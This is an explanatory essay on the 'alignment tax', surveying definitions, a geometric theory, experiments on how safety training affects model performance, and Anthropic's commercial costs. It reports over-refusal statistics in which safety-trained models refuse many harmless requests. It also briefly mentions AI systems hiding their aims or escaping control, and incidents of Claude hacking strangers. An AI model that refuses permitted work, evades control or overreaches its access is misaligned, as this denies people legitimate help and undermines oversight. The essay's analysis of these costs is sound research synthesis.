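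His other example contains a slip. A model needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, and he calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. But if there are 100 tasks, running 90 of them once and ten of them four times takes 130 runs, which is a tax of 30%. His formula counts all the runs on the hard tasks, although his definition counts only the extra ones. The same formula would give 200% for best-of-2 on every task, where he gives 100%. A tax of 40% would be right if the model first did all 100 tasks once, then discarded ten of the answers and made four new attempts at each of those tasks.

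Measuring the tax in computing has limits, too. A person or another program has to pick the best answer, which also takes work or computing. And extra computing cannot make up for every kind of loss. If safety training has taught a model never to discuss overdoses, it will probably refuse a nurse's question about them on the fourth attempt, as it did on the first.

How large an alignment tax is acceptable depends on who bears it. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because its customers can easily switch to a rival. A much larger tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to compete for customers. Suppose the alignment research needed for a new AI system would cost 1% as much as developing the system. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer might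 well accept. So someone who calls the alignment tax small should say for whom it is small.

### Whether the tax can fall below zero

Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, which makes the performance tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a LessWrong post, argues that a negative tax would be better than no tax. It holds that the money behind AI makes more powerful systems practically inevitable, and that if a safety technique also made systems much more capable, even companies that cared only about profit would have to adopt it to keep up with their rivals.

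Their main example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. They point out that GPT-4 was more useful and better aligned after this training than before. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* pitches the same idea to policymakers and investors, saying that alignment research is probably "key to maintaining a competitive edge".

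One commenter on the LessWrong post thought that the raw model was the wrong comparison, because raters reward answers for being helpful as well as harmless. If the company told raters to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and customers who complain about refusals would prefer it. Suppose a raw model completes 50 of 100 tasks, a model trained only to be helpful completes 82, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless completes 80. The tax is −30 tasks compared with the raw model and +2 compared with the helpful model. The second figure measures the capability lost by adding harmlessness training.

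The post accepts that a technique can serve safety or capability depending on how a developer uses it, but still predicts that researchers will discover methods that improve both together, so that no developer would want to leave the safety out. Such a method would have a negative tax even against the stricter baseline. GPT-4 is not a clear example, because its raters rewarded two things at once.

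Another objection was that alignment work has a cost, even when it improves the model, if the company could gain more capability by spending the same money on something else. The reply was that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. The same commenter would keep the word "tax" for methods that do not pay for themselves. Under that definition, if nine methods in ten paid for themselves, there would still be a tax on the tenth. This objection matters for honesty because companies have reason to adopt the nine methods without urging from safety advocates, so a minister deciding whether to require safety work mostly needs to know about the tenth.

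Another commenter distinguished the effect of alignment work on today's AI from the difficulty of building a safe AI powerful enough to transform the world. Most alignment work could improve current products, the commenter argued, while the easiest safe system of that kind remained much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The authors agreed, and also warned against safety-washing, which here meant passing off capability gains as alignment when they make nothing safer.

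The tax can be negative for a particular method on a particular task, compared with a particular baseline. The claim that alignment as a whole has a negative tax is much stronger, and examples of training that helped are not enough to establish it.

### The tax as an angle

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of when safety and capability conflict. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Just as two numbers can fix a point on a map, a list of *d* numbers fixes a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The theory assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. There is some evidence for this hypothesis. In several models, researchers have found a direction that largely controls whether the model refuses a request.

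The theory has four ingredients:

- The safety direction is the one in which the model's internal state must move to become safer.
- The capability direction is the one in which its performance at some task, such as arithmetic, improves fastest.
- The angle *a* is the angle between those two directions.
- The budget *B* is the greatest distance that alignment training may move the state. Developers impose a limit of this kind when they penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

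Young then works out the greatest possible safety gain, *S*, for any given change in capability, *C*:

*S* = *C* cos *a* + sin *a* × √(*B*² − *C*²)

The formula comes from splitting the move into a part along the capability direction and a part at right angles to it. The first part has length *C*, so by Pythagoras's theorem the second has length at most √(*B*² − *C*²). Each unit along the capability direction adds cos *a* to safety, and each unit at right angles to it, on the side nearer the safety direction, adds sin *a*. No training method with the same budget can exceed the total, and some move reaches it for every allowed value of *C*.

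Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as the square of cos *a*, which lies between 0 and 1. The table gives results for a budget of 1, so the greatest safety gain is always 1, because training can use the whole budget to move straight along the safety direction.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain if capability stays the same | Capability change at the greatest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
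| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The tax rate is the same at 60 and 120 degrees, and so is the safety a developer can gain while holding capability fixed. But making the model as safe as possible improves its capability by 0.5 at 60 degrees and reduces it by 0.5 at 120 degrees. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, and advocates and critics of the enabler frame disagree about that sign. A rate near 0 does mean that safety and capability barely affect each other, but a rate near 1 could mean that making a model safer either greatly improves its capability or greatly reduces it.

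Young's description of the zero-degree case is wrong for this reason. Young writes that safety and capability point in nearly the same direction there, and that "any safety gain comes at nearly one-to-one capability cost". But at zero degrees the formula reduces to *S* = *C*, so a safety gain of 1 comes with a capability gain of 1. The one-to-one loss is at 180 degrees, where *S* = −*C*. Young seems to have had in mind dangerous abilities, such as knowing how to make a poison, that share a direction with useful ones. Removing the danger does then remove the ability, but it means moving backwards along that direction, so safety points the opposite way and the angle is 180 degrees.

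The paper recovers the sign in a result that Young calls "negative tax". If improving a capability also moves the model towards safety, the improvement increases the safety gain available. Suppose a developer with a budget of 1 requires a capability gain of 0.2. At 60 degrees, the greatest safety gain rises from 0.87 to 0.95, but at 120 degrees it falls to 0.75. The theory therefore allows both what advocates of the capability version hope for and what critics fear, and only measurements of real models can show which applies to a given task.

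One model can have both kinds of angle, because each capability has its own direction. Safety training might improve a model's summaries of medical advice while making it worse at chemistry. The combined tax rate is not simply the sum of the separate rates, since capabilities can overlap.

### The part that larger models might remove

A model represents more concepts than its representation space has dimensions, so it cannot put all unrelated concepts at right angles to one another. Safety might overlap with arithmetic only because the space is crowded. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and would remain no matter how large the model was. Young therefore divides the tax rate into a part caused by crowding and an irreducible part.

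If unrelated capabilities point in random directions, the crowding part of the tax rate is on average their number divided by the number of dimensions. A hundred unrelated capabilities would add 0.1 to the tax rate in a space of 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in a space of 10,000. But if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the space stays just as crowded.

Young's example of an irreducible overlap is persuasive writing, which takes the same skills as manipulation, such as guessing what readers believe and anticipating their objections. Similarly, the chemistry that helps a student could help someone make a dangerous compound. But the irreducible part is a sum of squares, so it also has no sign to show whether the overlap helps or hurts. An overlap that never shrinks could be a permanent benefit. For example, knowing the facts and not making them up may overlap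 as much as persuasion and manipulation do, in which case training could improve both at once.

The theory suggests a test that developers could run on models of different sizes from the same family. If the tax rate for a task keeps falling as models grow, crowding was causing it. If the rate levels off above zero, some of the overlap comes from the task. Young also hopes that developers will be able to calculate the rates before safety training. The paper is purely theoretical and tries neither. Young shows how several earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, because they would also fit any other theory that allowed for anything from no trade-off to a complete one.

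The theory also assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, which may not be true, and large changes to a model could turn those directions. Its crowding estimate assumes a random arrangement, but real models learn structured ones. The theory covers average behaviour, not people who search for the one question that gets past a model's training, and Young expects safety against them to have a higher tax. It also takes the safety direction as given. If a developer has picked the wrong one, perhaps one that only makes a model sound cautious, the tax could be close to zero, and so could the gain in safety.

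### What benchmark scores leave out

Young knew of no earlier mathematical definition of the alignment tax, but *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), from the month before, defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is 3, and if it rises to 82, the tax is −2. Unlike Young's rate, this definition distinguishes a loss from a gain, and anyone who can run the tests can apply it.

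The result still depends on which tests the researcher chose and how the scores are averaged. If a model drops ten points in chemistry and stays level in nine other subjects, its average falls by only one point, which understates the loss for someone who uses it for chemistry. This definition also uses the raw model as its baseline, so gains from learning to be helpful can hide losses from learning to refuse.

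Benchmarks can also miss how pleasant or frustrating a model is to use. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, yet Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to raw models of similar size, which were hard to use because they were not trained to help. The scores therefore overstated the alignment tax for those customers. Scores can also understate the tax when a model is restricted. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. A test of picture quality would not detect this, because it counts only the pictures the system produces.

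The subtraction also leaves out what the training achieved. Losing two points may be worthwhile if the training stops a model from helping to design a pathogen, but not if it only makes the model apologise more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and fit with people's preferences together, and not assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

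The scores do not reflect the development and time-to-deployment taxes, so a model that took an extra year to align can get the same score as one that took a week. Researchers also need a finished aligned model before they can test it, so the subtraction covers only cases in which alignment succeeded well enough to produce one. A total tax on some future system would be impossible to measure this way, because there would be no aligned model to score.

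## What safety training and safeguards cost in performance

In experiments on many existing models, safety training sometimes improved performance on other tasks, often lowered scores by a point or two, and in the worst case cut scores on reasoning tests by two-thirds. Much of the variation comes from the training data and from whether the researchers did anything to protect the model's other abilities.

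### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic case because it showed both a gain and a loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers made it from GPT-3. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. In the last step, they trained InstructGPT using the second model's scores for its answers.

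People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a text supplied by the user (21% against 41%).

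But the practice stage lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. It did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this by mixing in text from GPT-3's original training, so that the model kept training on its old task while it learned the new one. The losses shrank on every test, and the score for continuing passages rose above GPT-3's, but the scores for translation and two reading tests remained lower than GPT-3's. The contractors liked the revised model just as much. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point was simpler but worked less well. It undid much of what the model had learned from the rankings and never fully restored the reading scores.

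Whether a customer gained or lost depended on the work. A translation agency was more likely to lose than a novelist. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what OpenAI's customers did with the models. Only about 18% was answering questions and classifying text, which standard tests mostly measure.

The training also used less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3 had needed. Leike's estimate of 5–20% is higher because it covers the whole development tax.

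InstructGPT is good evidence for the claim that safety serves capabilities, since the training that made the model follow instructions also made it more useful. It is much weaker evidence about how much performance is lost by making a model harmless, because the model mostly learned to do as it was told. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

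### Large models and small ones

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each test question. Only the two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, got better at writing Python, while small models got worse.

On Lambada, however, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, every model did slightly worse, and size made no clear difference. The same 14 conversations therefore improved the largest model's performance on one task and reduced it on another. Changing the layout of the questions affected the Lambada scores much more than the conversations did. This was also a very light form of alignment, since none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

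### The same model against three baselines

An experiment on Llama-2-7B, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained some versions of the model to answer straight away and others to reason first. They also trained some versions on examples of harmful requests. They then measured how often each version gave harmful answers, including to disguised requests, and how well it did on general tests.

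| Training | Harmful answers | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.32% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary answers | 39.71% | 45.29% |
| Ordinary answers and safety examples | 25.99% | 43.77% |
| Reasoned answers | 28.45% | 44.43% |
| Reasoned answers and safety examples | 7.57% | 44.14% |

The fairest comparison for the safest version is with the version that learned to reason but saw no safety examples. The safest version scores 0.3 points lower, a very small loss for a fall in harmful answers from 28% to under 8%. It scores about one point lower than the version that learned only ordinary answers. It scores 26 points higher than the raw model, but an advocate who credited safety with that gain would be wrong, because almost all of it came from teaching the model to answer questions at all.

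Hu and colleagues think ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to spot the surface signs of a bad request. To test this, they switched off the parts of two models that seemed most important for reasoning. A simple classifier using the models' internal states could then no longer tell true answers from false ones much better than chance, but it still separated harmful requests from safe ones almost perfectly. That would explain why reasoned refusals did better on disguised requests.

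### Reasoning models can lose a great deal

The largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers often make these by training an ordinary model further on worked problems. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of safety training after that stage.

They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question gets the same short piece of reasoning and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and specific to the question. They then tested the trained models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

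| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe by this measure, but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning performance by only seven points, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the ordinary Qwen. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of the tests they used.

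Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, this time testing reasoning only on science questions. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. They describe the pattern as a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but with SafeChain, LIMO32B got worse at reasoning without becoming safer.

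The other model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, lost only one point after training on SafeChain. SafeChain's answers also came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples reduce performance less when they resemble what the model would have written itself.

Tiansheng Huang, the first author, later helped test that guess. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. Where a rewrite rambled on without finishing or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. They then trained the model on the result. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge.

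| Safety examples | Score after training on the originals | Score after training on the rewrites | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

All six trained models handled at least 96% of harmful requests safely on average, up from 38% before training. The rewriting slightly lowered the average for DirectRefusal, from 99.5% to 96.3%, but the average stayed about the same for the other two sets.

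So a mismatch between the safety examples and the model probably caused much of the damage, but not all of it, since even the best of the three repaired models was nine points below where it started. Adding more of the original examples lowered reasoning further, and as few as ten were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the model could already recognize harmful requests and needed only a little training to refuse them. If they are right, many developers could get refusals with much less training.

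The scores are rough. Xie and colleagues cut off each answer after 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and s1.1-7B got only 28.7% on a broad test of knowledge on which an ordinary Qwen of the same size got 57.4%. Perhaps it reached the limit before it finished. Still, a fall from 57.8% to 18.5% is too large for test conditions to explain. It would be misleading to quote that fall as the performance lost to safety training, because the same researchers recovered most of the loss by having the model rephrase its training examples.

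### Turning alignment up and down

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a control that adjusts how strongly alignment training affects a model's behavior. At 0, the model behaves as it did before training on people's preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. At 1, it shows the full effect of that training, and at 2, the software exaggerates the effect beyond what the model learned. They tested the control on several models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

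| Model and test | Setting 0 | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 82.22% | 72.71% | 65.50% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 57.01% | 60.65% | 54.74% |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 71.39% | 70.37% | 69.31% |
| Llama, general knowledge | 59.78% | 59.91% | 60.01% |
| Qwen, avoiding common falsehoods | 56.37% | 58.44% | 61.05% |
| Llama, avoiding common falsehoods | 54.29% | 56.90% | 61.07% |

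At the normal setting, training on the same preference data lowered Qwen's mathematics score by almost ten points and raised Llama's by almost four. General knowledge scores hardly changed for either model. Both models became more truthful as the setting rose, which was the aim of the training. So the performance lost to a method depends on the model as well as the test.

Zhu and colleagues also found that Qwen got worse at the second turn of a conversation as they raised the setting, a loss that had little to do with values. In one example, after a model solved a puzzle about five parked cars, the user asked for the colours in order from last to first, and the model replied with a list of fashionable car colours. The preference data contained only single questions and answers, so the model had learned to ignore earlier turns. Extra training on longer conversations raised the score for second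 answers at the strongest setting from 5.58 to 7.06 out of 10. A developer who noticed this problem could fix it without giving up any safety.

### Trying to remove the tax

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious attempt to keep safety training from harming reasoning. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the method calculates one change that would make the model safer and another that would make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning.

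Suppose the reasoning change points due east, and the safety change is three steps west and four steps north. The method drops the three steps west and keeps the four north. In general, if *s* is the safety change and *r* is the reasoning change, and the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*

where *s* · *r* is the dot product, which is negative when the two changes conflict. What remains of the safety change is at right angles to the reasoning change. Sun and colleagues also favour reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so that they have less to cut away.

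This is close to the geometry in Young's theory, but a change at right angles to the reasoning direction leaves reasoning unharmed only if the step is extremely small. Real steps are larger, and small losses can add up over hundreds of them. The mathematics in *SAVeR²* limits the total loss but does not reduce it to zero.

Sun and colleagues measured large gains in safety with little change in performance. Average scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge went from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. Average safety scores rose from 31% to 83%, from 44% to 93% and from 66% to 94%, respectively.

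But some losses don't show up in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one programming test, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost three points in general knowledge. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its general-knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Their claim that the method is "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is too strong for these figures.

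The comparison also favours the method because the models kept practising mathematics and programming during the safety training. When Sun and colleagues left those problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores dropped in both subjects. To measure the full effect of the safety training on performance, they would have needed a model that had the extra practice but no safety training, which might have scored higher than either model in the comparison.

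Some researchers define safety's tax on performance in ways that rule out possible findings. Sun and colleagues count any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero, so their tax can never be negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but Llama's improvement in mathematics is a counterexample. The survey's summary of earlier work is more useful. It reports that the best remedy in one large comparison was to merge models, which usually means averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training, and that a slight loss remained.

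### When capability training makes models less safe

Developers also need to know how capability training affects safety, because they may have to give something up to restore any safety it removes. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, training the Qwen model to reason raised its share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), which ranked 32 open models from 13 families by how well they resisted harmful requests, including deliberate attempts to get round their training. The three safest were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, all of which can reason before they answer. Newer models from several developers were also more capable and safer than their predecessors.

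That fits the capability version of the enabler frame, but some reasoning models did very badly. The least safe included ordinary models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, a technique called distillation. They were consistently less safe than the same models before distillation. On one test with adversarial prompts, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave harmful responses 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% afterwards. Companies also put different amounts of effort into safety, so a ranking of their models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

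Li and colleagues ran a more informative comparison by testing each of four models with reasoning on and off, using a set of harmful requests. With reasoning on, 16.3% of responses were unsafe, compared with 9.3% with it off. Most of the difference comes from harmful material in the written reasoning, since only 10.8% of the final answers were unsafe with reasoning on. Reasoning did improve safety against the strongest attacks tested, apparently because it allowed the models to detect that an answer was becoming harmful and correct it.

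Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran the same kind of test on four sizes of Qwen3 and looked at final answers separately. Reasoning raised the unsafe share at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for the three smallest models. The largest has only 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for much bigger models.

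They also followed OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. In the non-reasoning branch, unsafe answers on one test fell from 35.4% to 4.8% when the model learned to imitate good answers, then rose to 9.8% after two more rounds of training. A company that tested the model's safety only after the first round would have reported about half the final rate.

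Latif and colleagues then tried to repair a small reasoning model called VibeThinker-3B. They made 30 slightly different copies of it, scored each copy for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and moved the original's parameters towards those of the best copies. They repeated this many times, each time pulling the parameters back a little towards their starting values. After training on only 30 different requests, the model was much safer and largely kept its ability in mathematics. However, the same model supplied the scores during training and judged the repaired version, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

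Li and colleagues conclude that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal at every stage. This would probably take fewer resources than repairing safety afterward, but developers would have to spend them again whenever they make a model more capable.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. They usually measure it with harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill weeds in a garden. Sun and colleagues compared several safety methods on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

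| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67% | 51.68% |
| SafeChain | 2.00% | 59.32% |
| STAR-1 | 35.00% | 94.26% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.67% | 97.05% |
| *SAVeR²* without harmless examples | 47.67% | 98.99% |
| *SAVeR²* with harmless examples | 22.33% | 96.05% |

The harmless examples in the last row are questions that look dangerous, paired with reasoning that explains why the model should answer them. Adding these to the training more than halved unnecessary refusals and lowered the safety score by three points. But the model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as it had before any safety training.

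In the earlier results for *SAVeR²*, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its average score on mathematics, programming and knowledge. But it has the same safety scores as the version without harmless examples, which refused nearly half of the harmless requests here. Its users would have noticed these refusals, which the capability tests did not measure.

The 22% refusal rate comes from questions the researchers picked because they are hard to tell from dangerous ones, so it is not the share of ordinary requests that such a model would refuse. Most people asking for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula would never see a refusal. Unnecessary refusals mainly affect people whose ordinary work sounds alarming, such as nurses, toxicologists, crime novelists and computer-security staff. A company could therefore truthfully say that few of its customers meet unnecessary refusals, even if a poisons clinic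 meets them all day.

### Computing costs

Safety training is mostly a one-time step, and it often takes little compute. Huang and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on eight high-end chips in about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and about 15 with SafeChain, whose examples are longer. At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips for DeepSeek-R1.

Safeguards that run while people use a model add a cost to every use. Some companies run a filter separate from the model. For example, when Li and colleagues sent harmful requests to the commercial model Grok 4.1 Fast, a separate safety mechanism returned error messages. If a filter needs a twentieth as much computing as the model it guards, it adds 5% to the computing for every answer, however little it cost to build. A company with a billion users will care more about this recurring cost than about the cost of the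 training.

Instructions also take up room in a model's context window. The 14 conversations that Askell and colleagues used to instruct their models ran to 4,600 words, more than half the window, and the models had to process them again with every question. The researchers found they could train most of the conversations' effect into a model and leave the text out, though contractors slightly preferred the version with the full text, choosing it about 53% of the time. The adjustable control that Zhu and colleagues built doubles the memory a model uses to keep track of a conversation.

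Reasoning about safety also adds overhead, because a model that first considers whether a request is harmful has to write more before it answers. Keeping that reasoning readable so that people can check it may mean giving up training methods that would make the model faster or more capable.

### Small models and simple refusals

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best commercial ones. The researchers also tended to add safety training briefly at the end, often with about a thousand examples. A leading company can mix safety with other training from the start, test the result and try again, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The largest performance losses in these experiments may therefore overstate the losses in such a company's models.

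The experiments may also understate the broader cost of safety, because they mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is one of the easier things to teach. The requests are not always very harmful, either. One example that Huang and colleagues discuss asks for "the f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model gave the right answer, which they counted as a violation. After training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

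Training a model to refuse rude questions has little to do with preventing the disasters that many safety researchers worry about most, such as an AI system hiding its aims or escaping its operators' control. A model could pass every test in these studies and still do either. Measures that might prevent such disasters could have quite different drawbacks. For instance, if a company required a person to approve each important step an AI agent takes, the agent's mathematics scores would stay the same, but it would spend much of its time waiting for approval.

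## What safety has cost companies in time and sales

The experiments on safety training could not measure release delays or lost customers, which matter more for the commercial and no-cost versions of the enabler frame. The best evidence on these losses is what companies have done. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because it presents itself as the careful company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly listed what it has lost by being careful.

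### Amodei's nine decisions

In October 2026, safety advocates criticised Anthropic over a leaked AI bill that it had drafted and shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's answer to its critics was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied on 21 October in a post on X. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei named nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic.

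The clearest example is a delayed release. Anthropic first had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not offer them to everyone until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, Constantin reports, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

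In Leike's terms, this was a time-to-deployment tax of about four months. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's clear lead in that area therefore lasted eight months at most, and ordinary customers could buy Mythos for only about half of that time.

Other safety decisions cost sales. Amodei said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this in their sales pitches against the company. The danger is real. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported such weapons. But the whole public benefits when Anthropic blocks a would-be attacker, while Anthropic can lose the sale when a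 biologist who keeps getting refusals switches to a competitor. If rivals win business by being less strict, the commercial version of the claim is false for this safeguard, at least among biologists.

Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control, and it lost a very large customer, the US government. It refused to give the US military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump announced in February that he had ordered every federal agency to give up Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

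*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the exchange by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the whole list. Some of the other items are weaker evidence that safety is expensive. One is Amodei's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law. Amodei says that backing it was politically perilous and that Anthropic wanted a stronger version. But the law also binds Anthropic's rivals, so it puts the company at less of a disadvantage than a rule it follows alone. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips, which may help it by holding back Chinese competitors. The commercial advantage can't be obvious, though, because OpenAI faces the same competitors and has stopped supporting the controls.

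Amodei also counted a policy essay, detailed reports on the company's models and a 5% contribution of stock to a public benefit fund. The stock is a gift, so it is little evidence of what it costs to make AI safe. Publishing warnings can also harm a company. In June 2026, the White House temporarily shut down Anthropic's flagship models, which *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes as the company's warnings being turned against it.

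Amodei was answering a critic, so he had a reason to make these sacrifices look large. Outsiders cannot easily check how many biologists chose another company, though they can check the dates of the Mythos release and follow the Pentagon dispute in court.

### Calvin's nine criticisms

Calvin had a list of his own, also with nine items. The table groups them and gives Amodei's answers as Mowshowitz reports them.

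| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. | This is ordinary business and began before he called for slower progress. |
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop alone. It also added a weaker safety framework with no binding rules for models it uses internally. | The company needed flexibility. |
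| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were mainly due to a misconfiguration, and later retreated from this. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have overridden much state law. | The company could have handled these better. |

Amodei wrote that his list far outweighs Calvin's, but the two lists cover different things. His contains occasions when Anthropic gave something up, while Calvin's mostly contains ways the company is moving fast or avoiding constraints. A company can make a real sacrifice by holding one model back for four months and still deserve Calvin's complaint if it spends far more on building the next one sooner.

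Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, and does not think any of them was a scheme. But he says that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of which the public could not see, left Anthropic little choice. One might have been a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it underestimated how much computing it would need, and a company short of chips loses less by withholding a model that takes a lot of computing to run from most customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

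### A defence that needs safety to be expensive

Calvin was really asking what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei could not have answered by saying that Anthropic cares about safety, because a company that did not care would say the same. He needed costly signals, economists' term for actions that would not be worth taking for someone who was only pretending. Holding Mythos back is such a signal only if Anthropic lost something by it, because a company interested only in profit would also have held it back if the delay increased profits.

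His defence therefore contradicts the no-cost version. It also fits badly with the commercial version, since decisions that all paid for themselves would simply be good investments and would reveal nothing about the company's motives. Amodei could reply that some safety work pays and some does not, or that Anthropic bears the costs now and will be rewarded later. Either might be true, but a customer or legislator who hears that safety is good for business would then need to know which safety work the speaker means.

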